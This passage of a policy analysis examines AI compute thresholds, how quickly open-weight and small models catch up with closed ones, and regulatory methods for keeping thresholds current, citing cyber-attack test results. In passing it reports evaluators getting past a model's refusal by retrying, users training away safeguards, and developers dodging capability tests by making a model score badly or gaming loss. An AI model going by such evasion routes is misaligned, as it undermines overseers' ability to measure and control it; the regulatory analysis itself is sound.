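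The lag is less clear on tests of general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public benchmark, so I expect the longer estimate to be more accurate.

The post also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 came out. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that the gap narrowed, though AISI measured only cyber ability.

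Open-weight models can also be only a few months behind closed models but well below the best of them in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index of model ability on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how long ago a closed model could do what open-weight models do now, and open-weight models may take more or less time to make their next gain than they took to make the last one.

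### The test of Kimi K3

In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned in its July study that its results couldn't predict when open-weight models would repeat those jumps. With a lag of four to seven months, they would do so between August and November.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

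The agencies also asked Kimi K3 to build working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved for about 20 of the flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long tasks but had no verified successes on the evaluator's hardest set.

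In July, three months after the April jump, open-weight models had not caught up with it, but they had gained an ability that matters for the argument about exemptions. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights. Kimi K3 is a large model, though, so its success is weak evidence of what a model on a home computer could do.

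### Why defenders need the lag

A model's weights are a large file. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Once people have copied a model, the developer can't monitor it or take it back, and users can train away its safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI got past the refusal without any retraining, by trying again a few times.

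Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Even if a government ordered everyone to delete it, nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted.

Defenders therefore have to use the best closed models to help repair their systems before an equally capable open-weight model comes out. The lag between the two models, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, is measured in months.

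Defenders may have less time to prepare than the lag between closed and open releases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes that lag from the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute and from the protection that defenders have put in place. A criminal with a stolen account for a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one. If the lag is five months, and a hospital gets access to the closed model only after two months and needs another two to install fixes, it has one month to spare. It has no time to spare if the maker of its scanners takes six months to issue a patch.

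### How quickly the compute requirement falls

The second kind of spread, from large models to small ones, depends heavily on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a model needs to reach a given capability. Better model designs, training methods and data all improve it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of improvement by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed a simple relationship:

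capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. At that rate, the natural logarithm of the compute needed for a given capability falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means the compute itself falls roughly sixfold.

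The result depends heavily on k. The yearly gain is fourfold with the value from Llama 2 alone and twentyfold with the value from Llama 3.1. The full range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

Other estimates vary just as widely. An older, much-cited estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is about threefold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6-fold with data and model size fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence, calls it "pretty shoddy", and gives a best guess of tenfold, with a likely range of 2 to 50.

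*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest well-known estimate, a sixtyfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. MIRI wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development, and a high figure makes that look more urgent. But the paper's method suits the question of spread quite well, because it tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each level, including levels that other models reached long before. The sixtyfold figure is a weighted average across levels, and the median is sixteenfold. MIRI forecast a fall of about twentyfold for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI points out that methods like this fit lines through a handful of models and sometimes produce absurd results, such as a gain of 30,000 times a year.

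A tenfold fall takes ln(10) / ln(yearly gain) years. The table shows this time for several of the estimates. Its last column uses the training compute of Llama 3.1 8B, 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in two years to match 10^26 today | Time until 7.2 × 10^23 matches 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.9 years | 3.9 × 10^25 | 10.5 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.5 years |
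| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.2 years |

With a sixfold gain, a developer in late 2028 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations today while using only about 3 × 10^24, well below even the European threshold of 10^25. That is enough compute to train a dense model with 30 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly the number of tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B.

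Such a small model would not necessarily be as good. The estimates are about compute, and a small model trained on a great deal of text usually learns less per operation than a larger one trained with the same total compute. Puri found that the model size needed for a given score fell about tenfold in a year. This is more direct evidence about size, but it comes from fairly easy tests.

### Routes below a training-compute line

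Developers can increase capabilities without waiting for better algorithms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists four ways to do this while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs.

Fine-tuning is the least worrying of these as a loophole. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that improving a model's predictions by a detectable amount takes about 14% more compute, and most fine-tuning adds less than 1%. The AI Act and the state laws also count fine-tuning compute towards a model's total.

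Reusing an existing model can save more training compute. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Two related methods come from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, the student learns from a teacher's demonstrations but can surpass it. In one experiment, the student needed only about a tenth as many steps to match a model trained from scratch. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier models to speed up the training of a new one. The new model took 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old one and 2 to 5 times less to beat it.

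Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume a saving of up to tenfold for all of these. For distillation, that figure rests largely on how much smaller students are than their teachers, and smaller students usually perform somewhat worse. In their comparison of models with equal performance, the best distilled ones used 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Epoch AI gives a more dramatic example, the early language model DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. But the missing 3% of performance could matter a lot if it covers the hardest tasks.

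A company could also train a teacher model above the threshold and release only the student. Regulators would then have to find out about a model that no customer has seen.

Expanding a model means adding parameters to an existing model and continuing its training instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76%. None of these savings should simply be multiplied by the yearly gains in the table, because Epoch AI thinks distillation and AI-written training data already account for part of those gains.

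The fourth route is to use more compute when running a model, which needs no extra training. A model that thinks for longer, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can sometimes match one trained with far more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can usually make up for a hundredfold difference in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then do some of the work of one trained with 10^26, an example that *Beyond Training* also gives.

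With that much extra computation, a job that normally takes a gaming card a minute would take between 100 minutes and 17 hours. Someone with one computer could find that worthwhile for a single valuable target, but not for sending thousands of emails. However, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped by a factor of five to ten each year, so a job that costs $100 now might cost $10 to $20 in a year.

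Existing law largely leaves inference unregulated. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* compared the AI Act, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none of them imposes duties on inference. The definitions in the newer state laws count only training and later changes to the model. Cloud companies could monitor heavy use, and *Beyond Training* finds that most of the tools for this are already in commercial use, but they are much less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

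### Whether the gains reach small training runs

All the arithmetic above assumes that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why it might not. In one hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25.

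In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements. The improvements they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that those they didn't test contributed less than a further factor of 10. That leaves at least a factor of 220 unexplained.

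They found that much of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI reads the results as showing that Transformers were about 6 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If the trend is extended to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical large run in 2023, the total gain from all improvements is about 3,400 times. On this account, new algorithms helped developers with big budgets far more than those with small budgets.

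This finding offers limited reassurance to anyone worried about small models, because the experiments used so little compute. Llama 3.1 8B took 55 times as much as the large run to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their trend, so it has already benefited from those gains. The finding would keep a 10^25 threshold effective only if the next improvements work mainly above that level. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't have enough data to test it.

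The experiments also stopped at about 10^18 operations, so the larger figures are long extrapolations. The experiments left out better data, reasoning training and distillation. Epoch AI notes that models improved a good deal in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

### Whether small models catch up with large ones

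If leading developers keep spending more, small models could improve quickly and still fall further behind. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the opposite will happen, because each extra unit of compute buys less than the one before. They use a standard formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, where C is the training compute adjusted for better algorithms:

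loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss cannot fall below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, enough for 10^20 operations. One never raises its budget, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. For both, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8.

Both developers' models start with a loss of 2.55. The gap reaches about 0.20 after three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the richer developer is spending about 340,000 times as much as the other for a loss only 0.09 lower.

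The argument assumes that both developers gain equally from better algorithms, which Gundlach's later experiments call into question. It also concerns models that learn to predict a fixed body of text, but Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that reinforcement learning may teach models skills that no amount of human text contains. In their real-world data, cheap models were catching up with the best ones when models were grouped by price, but the gap looked constant or even growing when models were grouped by number of parameters.

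*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel from the same group, limits the claim further. It proves that small-budget models eventually catch up on any measure with a maximum, such as a test marked out of 100. The leaders can stay ahead indefinitely on a measure without a maximum, such as the length of the task a model can complete.

The earlier example of an attack that fails if any step goes wrong shows the difference. Suppose a small model gets 2% of steps wrong and a large one 1%. They succeed 98% and 99% of the time on a single step, but 13% and 37% of the time on an attack of 100 steps. If both become ten times as reliable, their success rates on the 100-step attack rise to 82% and 90%, but on an attack of 1,000 steps the gap is about as wide as it originally was on 100.

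The measure with a maximum is the relevant one for a law meant to prevent one particular kind of harm. If breaking into a hospital network takes 100 steps, it still takes 100 when a leading model can manage 1,000, so small models would eventually be able to do it. The break-in becomes harder, though, if the hospital uses the leading model to repair its systems.

### What already runs on a consumer computer

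Epoch AI made the latest direct measurement of the delay, using data up to August 2025. It found that a single top-end gaming card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. For example, GPT-OSS-20B scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science questions in August 2025, equal to OpenAI's o1-mini on its high setting from eleven months earlier.

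Epoch AI compared models on science questions, general knowledge, an overall index and users' preferences in chat. It warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for such tests, so small models may take longer to catch up in practical use than the results suggest. None of the four measures involves a long attack on a network, a task on which small models seem to be furthest behind.

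More recently, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best score among such models on the same kind of overall index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 on the index doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20.

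The model that scored 47 was DeepSeek V4 Flash, the lighter version of DeepSeek-V4. It has 284 billion parameters, more than nine times the 30 billion cut-off for a small model, and fits on the laptop only because someone compressed most of them to about a quarter of a byte each. Such heavy compression can make a model worse, so the laptop copy may score below 47. But a law that used the 30 billion cut-off to define what "runs on a consumer computer" would already set the limit too low for expensive laptops.

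There is only a forecast for when the ability that GLM-5.2 showed in AISI's tests will reach consumer hardware. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects a model of that class to run on one gaming card in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027. That would be nearly two years after the release of Opus 4.6, the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched on the short hacking tasks. The delay would be about twice the longest that Epoch AI measured on general tests.

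## How a threshold can be kept up to date, and what each method costs

If Osman's forecast is right, a gaming graphics card will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by about the end of 2027, just before Illinois starts requiring annual audits of large frontier developers. Models can change faster than laws, so a law that sets a threshold needs a way to update it. The table compares five methods.

| Method | Who moves the threshold | What prompts a move | Small or open-weight models it would newly cover | How a developer could avoid it |
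|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute number in a law | The legislature | A new bill, often after an incident | None until the number falls; at 10^24, DeepSeek-V3 and the small Qwen3 8B | Stop training just below the number, or distil |
| Compute number an agency can change | The agency | A review of the technology | The same models, perhaps sooner | The same ways |
| Fraction of the largest training run | Nobody, since a formula moves it | A new largest run | Hardly any, because the number usually rises | Use less compute than the leaders |
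| Capability score | Whoever runs the test | New evidence about which scores are dangerous | Any model that scores high enough, if somebody tests it | Make the model do badly on the test |
| Compute filter, then tests | The agency, which sets both parts | A review of either part | Some large open-weight models, few small ones | Stay below the filter |

### Waiting for a new law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and only the legislature can change its threshold of 10^26 operations. If AB 1 passes in 2027, its lower threshold of 10^25 would normally take effect in January 2028. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 36-fold between those dates, and AB 1's tenfold cut would be too small to keep covering models of the same ability. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that compute would fall ninefold, and the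 cut would be about right.

Legislators could avoid the wait by writing a schedule into the law, such as a threshold that falls to a third of its value every year. But they would have to choose the rate in advance, and estimates of the yearly gain run from 1.6-fold to 60-fold. After three years, a schedule based on the lowest estimate would have cut the threshold by a factor of about 4, and one based on the highest by a factor of 216,000.

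A fixed threshold lets developers plan. That helps an honest start-up, but it also helps a company that wants to avoid the rules by stopping just below the threshold, for example at 9.9 × 10^24 operations when the threshold is 10^25.

### The argument over Europe's 10^25

The AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold without a new law. To do so, the Commission adopts a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Act directs the Commission to use this power when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can change the 10^23 indicator more easily, because that number appears only in its own guidelines.

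EU negotiators agreed on the compute threshold of 10^25 in December 2023. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The criteria for systemic risk were a lower priority. These are presumably the criteria that would let the Commission designate a dangerous small model without changing the threshold.

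Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months. EU lawmakers amended other parts of the AI Act during 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025 briefing, last updated October 2026), but the threshold was still 10^25 in December.

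The Commission has good reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the threshold would have had to rise 64- to 125-fold in three years, to around 10^27, to stay as far below the largest training runs as it was in late 2023. A threshold that high would no longer cover models that were at the frontier in 2023 but are ordinary now.

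Gains in algorithmic efficiency, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls three- to sixfold a year, a developer in late 2026 could match a late-2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using between 4.6 × 10^22 and 3.7 × 10^23. Training Llama 3.1 8B took more than that. A threshold designed to keep covering the same capability would therefore include many small models, and it would be at least 1,700 times lower than one designed to rise in proportion to the largest training runs.

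The Commission has to decide whether the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models or prevent a particular harm, because a compromise wouldn't achieve either aim. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. But a law meant to prevent a particular harm should set its threshold without reference to the frontier, because a model that can shut down a hospital is no safer when a better model appears.

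Even so, the Commission has little reason to lower the threshold to match every gain in efficiency. The 10^25 threshold was based on the models of 2023, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to them or to the small models that have since overtaken them on many tests. The level of capability worth tracking is probably well above that of 2023. If tests showed that a model needed 10^26 operations to reach that level in 2026, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would reduce the requirement to 10^25 in about 15 months. The Commission could then justify keeping the threshold at 10^25 for now and lowering it later.

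Raising or lowering the threshold also has drawbacks for open-weight models. If it rose to 10^26, new models on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and their developers could then also seek the open-source exemption. Lowering it to 10^23 would apply the heaviest duties to hundreds of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025, of which only 156 met its standard for a notable model.

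### How many models are above the threshold

A threshold fixed at 10^25 will cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning forecast how many by projecting the world's total AI computation, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers use 30% to 40% of it to train models they release, and divided that amount among large and small training runs in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contained 90% of the results.

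| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The latest published count fits the forecast up to mid-2025. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it thinks took at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thinks probably took fewer but can't rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, when the forecast's median would have been about 34. The list therefore gives only a minimum for December 2026 and can't test the forecast of 77. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Kumar and Manning built their forecast from Epoch AI's data.

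The number of models with legal duties in Europe could be lower than in the forecast or Epoch AI's list. Kumar and Manning note that some Chinese models may never reach the European market and that video generators may not count as general-purpose. Epoch AI's list includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo. The number could also be higher, because neither the forecast nor the list counts modified versions separately, and a company that modifies a model heavily enough takes on a developer's duties.

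Forecasts for 10^26 are less certain. In May 2025, Epoch AI's median forecast was about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its slower scenario gave 10 models and its faster scenario gave 80. If other developers resemble Anthropic, which kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26, the slower scenario is probably more accurate.

A regulator can't settle from outside whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Epoch AI often has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the Chinese open-weight model Qwen2.5 72B, which would put the model above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but training actually took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

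Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could cope with the growing number of models either by hiring more staff and lightening the duties on less risky models, or by excluding some models from the rules altogether. Either option would require regulators to work out which models are less risky, and they can't do that from training compute alone.

### Following the largest training run

A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models steady. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers any new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, although the 90% range ran from 6 to 35. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a different relative threshold for research, defining a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released.

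A steady caseload would suit a regulator with a fixed budget, but the threshold can move abruptly. Before February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. xAI's release of Grok 3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26, would have raised the threshold ninefold to 4.6 × 10^25. The rules would then no longer have covered a new model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, even though such models were no safer than before.

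Developers would also have trouble planning. A company can't tell before training whether its model will be in the top ten, because that depends on runs its competitors keep secret. Kumar and Manning's version reduces the problem by fixing the threshold for each quarter, based on the largest model at the start of that quarter. A large run can take longer than three months, though, so the law would need to specify which quarter's threshold applied. Regulators would need audited compute figures, since a company that exaggerated its largest run would raise the threshold for everybody.

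A relative compute threshold tends to get worse at covering dangerous small models over time. It rises as leading developers use more compute, while better algorithms and distillation make dangerous abilities possible with smaller training runs. Hooker's index of risk would avoid some of this problem because it includes performance.

### Why training loss isn't enough

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pre-training loss as a shared measure of progress. Loss falls when developers find better algorithms or data, even if their training runs stay the same size, so it captures progress that compute doesn't. For this reason, a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called loss "directionally much better than just compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

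Pachocki wanted to slow development. Developers would agree on a series of limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A law could also use loss to decide which models it covers. In principle, it would then cover a small model that predicted text as well as a large one.

OpenAI also published its own figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A regulator who watched only training compute could miss such an acceleration if it came from better methods.

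Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December with evidence that loss misses much of what happens after pre-training. The table gives his figures as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
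| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnet models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, because OpenAI had added a great deal of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower score, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. A compute threshold works slightly better because the AI Act and the state laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, though they don't measure how much the model gains from it.

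Loss is also easy to manipulate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, relays his point that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. This would cost almost nothing. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models misbehave.

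Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data, so a regulator setting a legal threshold would also need a single collection of text that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret. For small models, the more serious problem is that loss may not reflect abilities added after pre-training. Someone can take an open-weight model with unremarkable loss and train it to hack without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

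### Using a capability score

Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's general capability score, its results on tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors in the companies to check the figures.

The capability score comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a method from exam design called item response theory. It compares students who took different exams by estimating each student's ability and each exam's difficulty together. For AI models, the relationship is roughly:

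expected score on a test = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

Here a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because every test is on the same scale, evaluators can add a harder one when models get nearly everything right on the old ones, and a legal threshold of, say, 150 on that scale would keep its meaning. A threshold of 80% on one test would lose its meaning because developers' training data soon includes the answers to public tests.

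The score is imprecise. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so it would be unclear whether the model meets a threshold of 155. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page that summarises Anthropic's method, the company's version of the index covers about 300 models but relies mostly on internal tests, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A law would have to specify which version it uses and who maintains it.

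A fixed score for general capability would cover small models automatically as they improved enough to reach it. But a small model fine-tuned for hacking could be dangerous and still have a mediocre general score. A law about cyberattacks would do better to use a cyber score, as the classified US benchmark does.

### The budget behind a test score

A model's score also depends on how much computation the testers let it use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, evaluators raised the token budget step by step. About 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks took the models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million.

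AISI also estimated the longest tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

A legal threshold based on a score must specify the token budget, or a developer could stay below it by ending the test early. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which scores stop rising. A larger budget doesn't always raise scores. On a set of health questions, every model reached its best score within the usual budget. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it works.

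For small models, it may be better to set the testing budget in dollars rather than tokens. On AISI's simulated corporate network, one run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a test with equal token budgets would understate what an attacker could do with the cheaper model for the same money. Small models should cost even less to run, which also makes thorough testing more affordable. AISI finds that week-long tasks take billions of tokens, but at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price, a billion tokens would cost about $12.

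### The cyber thresholds developers set for themselves

Leading developers already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of six companies as they stood in January 2026.

| Company | What a model must be able to do to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them |
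| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, or cause widespread economic damage through fraud |
| Microsoft | At the "high" level, help a person of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks |
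| OpenAI | At the "high" level, automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |

Microsoft and OpenAI also have a "critical" level above "high", and Microsoft has two levels below "high". None of these thresholds depends on a model's size or training compute, so in principle a company would apply them to its smallest model as well as its largest. Most of the thresholds concern either help for people with limited skill or attacks that need no human.

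The small models in public tests mostly don't meet these standards. The servers that Qwen3.6-27B broke into had no defences, and even the much larger Kimi K3 has only been shown to succeed against weakly defended networks. Meta's fraud threshold may be the easiest for small models to approach, since Puri's estimates suggest that cheap hardware could run large phishing campaigns. However, he didn't show that the campaigns would work.

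The wording leaves a lot to the companies' judgement. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers haven't agreed on what "significant" help means or which targets count as well defended. It also leaves open how to treat a model that gives thousands of novices a little help each rather than giving one attacker a lot. Small models are most likely to do serious damage in this way, so lawmakers who copied these thresholds would have to settle that question.

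Each company also changes its own threshold and judges its own models. A company about to release a profitable product has a reason to decide that the help the product provides isn't significant. The state laws require large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold changes. But developers that train only smaller models don't have to publish one, and Alibaba, whose Qwen models did best among the small ones in several cyber tests, isn't among the six companies.

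### Filtering by compute before testing

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers use a compute threshold to decide which models need attention, then compare each of those with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable in the area of concern. The Forum's members would have to follow any law based on this approach, so they have an interest in keeping the list of models short. But regulators have a similar reason to want a short list.

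Suppose 10 of 2,000 models are dangerous. A test catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The regulator can test every model or only the 100 that took the most compute to train, which include 7 of the dangerous ones. The figures are averages, so they include fractions of a model.

| Approach | Tests | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
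|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 2,000 | 2,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Test the 100 largest by training compute | 100 | 6.65 | 3.35 | 4.65 |

Most of the flagged models are dangerous if the filter is used, but more than nine in ten are harmless if it isn't. Testing the other 1,900 models finds 2.85 more dangerous ones and wrongly flags another 94.85. At $10,000 per test, this costs $19 million, or about $6.7 million for each additional dangerous model. That would be cheap if each one could cause a catastrophe, but expensive if each one only made some existing frauds slightly easier.

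The false alarms are easier to reduce. If the regulator tested every model and then gave the 109 flagged ones a second, independent test with the same accuracy, about 9 dangerous models and 5 harmless ones would remain. The regulator would find more dangerous models than the filter does, with about as many false alarms. In practice, two tests tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the second would help less than these figures suggest. The regulator would still have to pay for the first 2,000 tests.

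The filter's main weakness is the 3 dangerous models outside the top 100, which it would miss however good the test is. Algorithmic progress and distillation would make this worse. If only 3 of the 10 dangerous models were among the 100 largest a few years later, the same filter would find 2.85 of them and miss more than 7. The regulator would see fewer dangerous models and might conclude that the rules were working.

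To notice this, the regulator would have to test some models below the filter. A random sample would probably miss the dangerous ones because they are so rare. With 3 among 1,900 models, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 85% of the time. The regulator would do better to select models using criteria such as high scores on public hacking tests, wide use, or distillation from a model that had already failed the test. If 100 models chosen this way included 2 of the 3, testing them as well as the 100 largest would, on average, find 8.55 dangerous models and wrongly flag 9.55 harmless ones. That is 90% as many dangerous models as testing every model would find, with a tenth as many tests.

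The reference model in the Forum's approach also has to be chosen carefully. If a developer compares each new model with the previous one, a series of small improvements may never count as a material change, even though fifteen improvements of 5% each would roughly double a model's ability. The regulator could prevent this by keeping the same reference model for several years, or by choosing one whose risks it already understands.
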